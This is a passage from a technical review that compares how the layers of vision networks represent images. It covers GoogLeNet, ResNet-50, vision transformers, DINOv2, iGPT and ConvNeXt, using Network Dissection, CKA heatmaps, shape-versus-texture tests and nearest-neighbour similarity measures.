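Other researchers have compared the two designs, or close relatives, without using maps of inputs. The networks date from 2014 and 2015, so these comparisons are historical, but they help readers judge what kind of difference to expect.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many filters respond to something that people have a word for. They combined existing collections of images labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and generated a colour label for every pixel. For each filter, the method has four steps:

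1. Record the filter's activations over the whole collection and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked region and the concept's region by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), calculated over all the relevant images together.
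4. Call the filter a detector for its best concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which counts the different concepts detected by at least one filter. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 scored highest, followed by VGG (a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014), GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This result does not directly apply to ResNet-50.

The ranking depends on whether one counts unique detectors in total or per filter. A journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), added the architecture DenseNet in second place, but VGG came first in unique detectors per filter. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) shows how much the number of filters matters. Among networks trained on ImageNet, 858 of the 2,048 filters in the ResNet layer detected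 objects, covering 75 different objects, while 49 of the 256 filters in the AlexNet layer did, covering 21. That gives ResNet 3.7 different objects per 100 filters and AlexNet 8.2. Dog detectors were the most common in both networks, which fits the prominence of dogs on the maps.

The choice of layer may also put GoogLeNet at a disadvantage. The *Network Dissection* project page shows leading filters for five concepts, from networks trained to recognise places. These are the higher of the two IoU scores shown for each concept:

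| Concept | GoogLeNet | Block | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.137 | 4e | 0.142 |
| Dog | 0.203 | 4e | 0.216 |
| Train | 0.145 | 5b | 0.293 |
| Plant | 0.139 | 4e | 0.126 |
| Airplane | 0.164 | 4e | 0.172 |

Apart from trains, the two networks perform almost equally. Four of GoogLeNet's five best filters are in block 4e, two blocks before the end, so a count restricted to the last layer misses them. Five chosen concepts cannot overturn the ranking, but they suggest that GoogLeNet ranks lower partly because of which layer Bau and colleagues counted.

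Only AlexNet was retrained, from three new random starts, and each run gave a similar number of detectors. This makes it less likely that chance produced the ranking, but the other architectures might vary more, and similar totals do not mean that the same concepts appear each time.

### How much is a detector worth?

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a filter's marked region and a concept's region each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only about 8 pixels to meet it. At the same sizes, even the dog filter in GoogLeNet, with an IoU of 0.203, would share only about 34.

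Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether such filters can detect objects. They measured hit rates and false-alarm rates for filters in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors. The hit rate is the share of a category's photographs that activate the filter above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other photographs that do. The filters had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. In AlexNet, which Gale and colleagues studied most closely, even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

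Part of the disagreement is about the word "detector". Nearly all of the 60 images that most activate a filter can show lamps even if the filter doesn't respond to most other lamps, and we can't see this from the top images alone. Gale and colleagues are right that one filter is a poor basis for saying that a network recognises an object. Network Dissection can still be a fair way to compare networks if we read its count as the number of filters that respond to a given thing more than to other named things.

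In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. This matters for UMAP Tour because CKA, Procrustes similarity and UMAP are all unaffected by rotations of the activations, so none of them could show this loss.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50 and again found fewer detectors after rotation. It also tested a ResNet-50 trained without the step that sets negative activations to zero at the end of each block. This network had far fewer concepts with a matching filter even before rotation, and rotation did not lower the number. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks the step, gained detectors when rotated.

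This experiment supports a claim about architecture better than a comparison of GoogLeNet with ResNet-50 can, because the modified ResNet-50 differs from the original mainly in one operation. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 differ in depth, width, block design and often training procedure, and any of these could cause a difference between them. The result also has an explanation. Setting negative values to zero treats each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that rotated axes would not have.

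### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared how the finished networks behave. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, by transferring the texture of one photograph to the object in another. People and networks had to choose one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

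| | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks mostly followed texture. GoogLeNet followed shape somewhat more often than ResNet-50, by 9 percentage points.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, an increase more than six times the gap between the original ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its five best guesses included the right label 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the original.

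Later work questioned how well the original percentages describe a network in general. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the test pictures contained much more texture than shape, partly because the texture also filled the background. When the researchers replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. The preference also rose with the size of the object, because an object's area grows faster than its outline.

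ResNet-50's 22.1% thus depends partly on the pictures used. The comparison with GoogLeNet is more reliable, since both networks were tested on the same pictures, but the 9-point gap could shrink or grow with a different background. The objection does not apply to the experiment with painted photographs, because both versions of ResNet-50 were given the same test.

These results do not explain GoogLeNet's cluster of electronics, buildings and clothing, but they do offer a way to investigate the maps, because the probe set can be any collection of images. Feeding both networks the pictures whose shape and texture conflict would show at which layer a cat with elephant skin starts to be grouped with elephants instead of cats, and whether that happens earlier in ResNet-50.

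### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Günther and colleagues tested how well the similarity of photographs in neural networks matches human judgments. In their main comparison, 480 participants rated the similarity of 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair's activations at each layer of 26 networks, and computed the rank correlation between these values and the human ratings. They did the same for four other tasks. The table gives the results for one layer from each of the two networks.

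| What people did | GoogLeNet, block 5a | ResNet-50, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how alike two photographs are | 0.774 | 0.679 |
| Rated how alike two named things look | 0.666 | 0.643 |
| Rated how typical a photograph is of its label | 0.361 | 0.327 |
| Told two photographs apart quickly | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| Responded to a photograph shown after another | −0.088 | −0.128 |

In the last task, people tend to respond faster after seeing a similar photograph, so a more negative number is better. ResNet-50's layer did better on this task than any other layer. GoogLeNet's layer did best on the first two tasks and had the best average rank across all five, although GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet less accurately than most of the networks tested.

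The gap of 0.095 on pairs of photographs probably overstates the difference between the networks, because ResNet-50's layer was chosen for the table based on its success on the last task. Another ResNet-50 layer may match the similarity ratings better. No ResNet-50 layer scored above 0.774, the highest score in the study, so GoogLeNet does lead on this task for these two trained copies, but by an uncertain amount.

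Günther and colleagues speculate that training networks for accuracy pushes them towards fine details. Ordinary training penalizes mistaking a spotted salamander for a European fire salamander as much as mistaking it for a toaster, while people judge similarity more by overall form. Their data fit this explanation only loosely. Agreement with people was highest at accuracies of around 65% and 75%, close to those of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 respectively.

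The layer that agreed best with the similarity ratings is a convolution inside block 5a, the block that Li and Scheidegger compared with ResNet-50. The ratings are public, so a researcher could check whether people also find pairs that combine electronics, buildings and clothing alike. If they do, GoogLeNet's odd cluster may reflect a resemblance that ResNet-50 represents less strongly. Otherwise, it becomes more likely that GoogLeNet had not yet separated these photographs.

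## How depth, width and transformers change the layers

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 differ in many ways, so it is hard to trace a difference between their maps to a single cause. To study the effects of depth, width and layer type, researchers have trained families of networks and compared all their layers, usually with heatmaps of CKA scores.

### Reading a heatmap with hundreds of layers

The layers in these heatmaps often include every intermediate step, such as normalisation and the addition at the end of a skip connection. A heatmap of ResNet-164, whose name counts only its convolutional layers, therefore has at least 500 rows. Comparing a ResNet with itself usually produces a fine checkerboard, like the grid pattern that Kornblith and colleagues traced to the skip connections. In a heatmap of two different networks, the bright diagonal band bends if one network reaches a similar arrangement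 at a smaller fraction of its depth than the other.

Computing so many scores takes a lot of memory. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) reduced memory use by processing the images in batches of 256. They calculated the three H terms of debiased CKA for each batch and averaged each term over the batches before dividing. They proved that these averages approach the values for the whole dataset, so the batch size does not shift the score.

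### Blocks in very deep and very wide networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with up to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width, using ten random starts for each design. The smaller networks showed only the checkerboard. The larger ones showed a big bright square, mostly in the last two of the three stages, which meant that many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. The researchers called this the block structure, and it also appeared in networks without skip connections.

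Whether blocks appear depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers trained the same designs on fewer images, narrower networks developed blocks too. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and blocks appeared only at greater depths on CIFAR-100.

The layers in a block seemed redundant. Nguyen (2021), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, suggested that they may not refine the representation as efficiently as expected. Two tests supported this. Simple classifiers trained on each layer hardly improved from the start of a block to its end. Deleting parts of the middle stage one by one, while keeping the skip connections, had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block but a larger effect in networks without one.

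When the researchers compared two large networks that differed only in their random initial weights, the layers outside the blocks were somewhat similar between the two networks, but those inside were very different. This is puzzling because, if a block held something important about the photographs, one would expect both networks to have learned it.

### A few images produce the blocks

Inside a block, the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) explained a large share of the variance and stayed almost the same from layer to layer. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that most images had small values along this direction, but a minority had values orders of magnitude above the median.

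These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. A solid image in the right shade of blue activated the first network more strongly than the original photograph had, while a plain white image did not. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In a network trained on tissue slides, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds.

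The researchers then left the most dominant 10% of images (1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images) out of the comparison, and the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 100 images was enough.

CKA gives more weight to large directions, which explains both the bright blocks and the mismatch between random starts. In the earlier example, two layers that shared one strong direction but none of their 100 weak ones had a CKA of 0.99, so layers in a block can look almost identical while arranging most images differently. If the two layers shared all the weak directions but not the strong one, their CKA would be 0.01, although their Procrustes similarity would still be 0.5. Two networks can therefore look unrelated under CKA even when they arrange most images alike.

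This undermines the heatmap as evidence of redundancy. The simple classifiers and the deletion test do not depend on CKA, so their results still suggest that some layers in these networks contribute little to accuracy. But Nguyen and colleagues found that layers inside a block still transform their inputs non-linearly.

Depth and width do not inevitably produce blocks. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-100. Randomly mixing parallel branches of the network during training also removed the blocks, and starting from weights trained on another dataset reduced them. All three changes made networks with different random starts more alike. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as expected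 if background colour caused them.

Two heatmaps can show the same block but depend on different images. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer. Researchers who find a block should therefore redraw the heatmap without the images that have the largest activations. These experiments used large networks and small datasets, so blocks may be less common in networks trained on far more data.

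### Where wide and deep networks make mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues also trained 100 deep, narrow networks and 100 shallower, wider ones on CIFAR-10 and compared their answers. The two groups had nearly the same average accuracy, but they differed on individual images much more than two groups of deep networks with the same architecture did.

The ImageNet networks were versions of ResNet-50 with only the third stage made wider or deeper. The wide and deep versions differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance at the threshold used. Three of the five classes that most favoured the wide networks were scenes: seashore, library and bookshop.

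| ImageNet classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 68 kinds of structure or geological formation | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 62 kinds of consumer goods | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 118 kinds of dog | 81.6% | 81.6% |

These differences are unlikely to be accidents of training, given so many random starts, but a gap of 0.3 percentage points would rarely matter to someone choosing a network. Differences between classes explained only 11% of the variation in which images favoured one design. Nguyen attributes the different errors to the networks' internal differences, which is plausible, but comparing accuracies does not test this explanation.

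### ResNets and vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each block, self-attention updates every token with information from all the others, however far apart their patches are, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which gathers information from the whole image and which the model uses to predict the image's label.

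*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared two ResNets with several vision transformers, mostly trained on the same 300 million images. The ResNet heatmaps had distinct stages, with low similarity scores between early and late layers. The transformer heatmaps were much more uniform, and even early and late layers were fairly similar.

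The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and its upper half resembled the next third. For example, the first 60 layers of ResNet-50 matched about 25 layers of ViT-B/32, a medium-sized transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. The last third of the transformer matched no part of the ResNet well, probably because those layers mainly process the class token.

Self-attention may explain the early match. Each attention layer has several "heads", which gather information separately. In the lowest layers of the transformers, some heads drew mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads in the first block with the early ResNet layers and found that CKA was lower for heads that drew on more distant patches. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image in a single layer, while a ResNet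 needs many layers to do so.

Skip connections help explain why the transformer's layers are uniform. In transformers trained without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. This is good evidence that the connections carry the representation forward. But the connections could also carry forward a few dominant inputs, so the experiment does not show that the uniformity extends to most images.

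Some of the differences come from how the networks produce their answer. In the last block of a standard ViT, a token was still most similar to the patch at its own position, especially away from the edges of the image. Positions in the ResNet were much less distinct. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before classifying, and in a ViT trained to do the same, tokens lost much of their link to position.

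Kondapaneni and colleagues checked the match between layers using concepts instead of CKA. They extracted concepts separately from each layer, correlated the concept strengths over the same image patches, and averaged the best matches. Layers 0 to 25 of ResNet-50, about half of the 49 they used, were most similar to layers 0 to 3 of ViT-S, a third of the 12 blocks in this small vision transformer. Rank correlations, which a few extreme values cannot dominate, gave very similar results throughout their study.

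The two studies support each other well. The concept comparison alone cannot show that architecture caused the result, because its ViT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, while its ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues trained both designs on the same images.

The pattern still depends on the training data. In *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023) trained a small ViT and a ResNet-18 on three small-image datasets. The ViT was much less accurate than the ResNet on CIFAR-10 (81% against 93%) and CIFAR-100 (54% against 71%), and the match between early ViT layers and later ResNet layers disappeared. On photographs of house numbers, both networks reached about 95% accuracy and part of the pattern returned, but the ViT now needed more layers to match the ResNet.

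Zhu and colleagues suggest that house numbers are simple enough for the ViT to learn to use local detail. The amount of data could also explain this, since they describe the house-number set as having 600,000 images, compared with 50,000 training images in each CIFAR set. Raghu and colleagues similarly found that when large transformers were trained only on ImageNet, the lowest layers did not learn to attend to nearby patches, and the networks performed much worse.

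### Four models, layer by layer

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, used a measure based on neighbours, which a few distant images can hardly affect. For two layers A and B and N images, the information imbalance is approximately

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × the average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A

With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is about 1, so lower values mean greater similarity.

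Unlike CKA, the imbalance between two layers can depend on the direction of comparison. Suppose layer A groups dogs by breed and background, while layer B groups them only by breed. An image's nearest neighbour in A has the same breed, so it is also fairly close in B. But the image's nearest neighbour in B may have a different background and be far away in A. The imbalance is then lower from A to B, a sign that A holds information that B lacks.

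Mahaut and Baroni applied this to four models:

| | iGPT | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Trained to | Predict the next pixel | Learn from unlabelled images | Classify | Classify |
| Parameters | 1.36 billion | 1.14 billion | 350 million | 304 million |
| Change between neighbouring layers | Very small | Smooth | Erratic | Smooth |
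| Late layers group images by simple visual properties | Strongly | Strongly | Much less than early layers | Much less than early layers |
| Late layers group images by meaning | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |

Layers at similar relative depths were usually the most similar across models. The exception was iGPT, whose layers were all within 0.15 of one another and most resembled the early layers of the other models. The smooth changes in ViT and DINOv2 support the CKA finding that transformers alter their representations gradually, without relying on a few dominant directions.

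In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the imbalance changed less smoothly from layer to layer than in the other models. Measured from the network's middle layer, it was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of such changes was at least 0.1, compared with less than 0.05 in the other models. Using 100,000 images did not make ConvNeXt's curve smooth.

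To study simple visual properties, the researchers selected images with high, medium or low edge density, colour warmth or texture complexity. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared one of its categories, compared with 15.2% by chance. The share fell sharply in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT, where it peaked at 51% in the middle layers.

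To test for meaning, they used photographs that several people had named and checked how many names neighbouring photographs shared. The overlap increased with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, but in iGPT it was low throughout and peaked in the middle layers. All four models grouped images by simple properties in earlier layers than they grouped them by meaning, but in iGPT the grouping by meaning mostly disappeared in later layers. This makes sense for a model that predicts pixels, since the colour of the next pixel depends more on nearby pixels than on what the picture shows.

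The other models predicted neighbours in DINOv2's late layers poorly. From layer 33 onwards, the imbalances were above 0.4 and reached 0.92 from an early iGPT layer. DINOv2's late layer predicted iGPT's neighbours with an imbalance of at most 0.6 and ViT's with at most 0.4, while ViT's predictions of DINOv2 reached 0.6. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2 keeps more information in its late layers than the other models do. The evidence is good for iGPT and ViT, but for ConvNeXt the imbalance was about 0.5 in both directions. DINOv2 is also more than three times the size of ViT and ConvNeXt, so its extra capacity may contribute.

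The researchers attribute ConvNeXt's behaviour to its layers specialising in different subjects. In one extreme example, the accuracy of a simple pizza classifier fell from 100% at one layer to 50% at the next few, then returned to 100%. This is weak evidence, because they tested each classifier on a tenth of the validation images, which would include only about five pizzas. When they trained classifiers for all the categories of three other datasets together, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose about as steadily as ViT's and DINOv2's.

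### Architecture, objective, data and seed

Architecture seems to matter most for how a representation develops through the layers, while the training objective has more influence on what the last layers keep. ViT and ConvNeXt have different architectures, but both were trained to classify and both lost much of their grouping by colour and texture. DINOv2 and iGPT are transformers like ViT but were trained with objectives other than classification, and they kept that grouping.

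In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with their texts, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and reproduce its own representations from partial views. They trained a separate network to reconstruct photographs from each model's last layer. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes tested. The training data also differed somewhat, since SigLIP used English texts and SigLIP2 used texts in many languages, but both datasets came from the same source. The added objectives are therefore the most likely reason that SigLIP2 kept more detail.

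The convolutional design probably contributes to ConvNeXt's erratic changes from layer to layer, but the training objective, the amount of data or both can reduce them. Mahaut and Baroni examined a ConvNeXt trained with the method of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and another trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Both changed more smoothly than the ordinary ConvNeXts, but less smoothly than the transformers. Size also mattered for the ordinary ConvNeXts, where the three smaller models had jumps of up to 0.9, but it made little difference to DINOv3 transformers.

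The broadest comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, covers only models' representations at or near their output. It calculated CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation was 0.756. Relative similarity was most consistent among models trained without labels or text, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on images with text. Whether a model was convolutional or a transformer made little difference.

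This result is compatible with the heatmaps of ResNets and transformers, because it concerns whether similarities are stable across datasets and leaves out the early and middle layers, where the two architectures differ in how fast they combine distant parts of an image. In the same study's map of model similarities, models grouped by objective, with no clear grouping by architecture or size. But objective and training data were confounded, since only models trained on images with text had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k had used labels.

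The amount of training data affects later layers more than early ones. Raghu and colleagues trained the same transformers on different shares of their 300 million images. With only 3% of the data, the early layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on all the images. The later layers needed far more data to become similar, particularly in the larger transformer.

The content of the training data also affects the concepts a network learns. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bird photographs and compared its last-layer concepts with those of other ResNet-18s. A network trained with a different random seed had very similar concepts. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds produced only slightly more mismatches, although accuracy on all the birds fell from 34% to 25%. Adding photographs of cars produced many more mismatches, and starting from a network trained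 on ImageNet produced the most. Each condition had only one or two networks, but the order is what one would expect.

The effect of the seed depends on how much of the training it controls. Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated their comparison of DINO and MAE with a second seed for both models, and the average concept similarity stayed the same. But the seeds changed only the fine-tuning, so every copy of DINO started from the same pretrained weights. Copies trained separately from the start could differ more, as the large ResNets with blue and white dominant images did.
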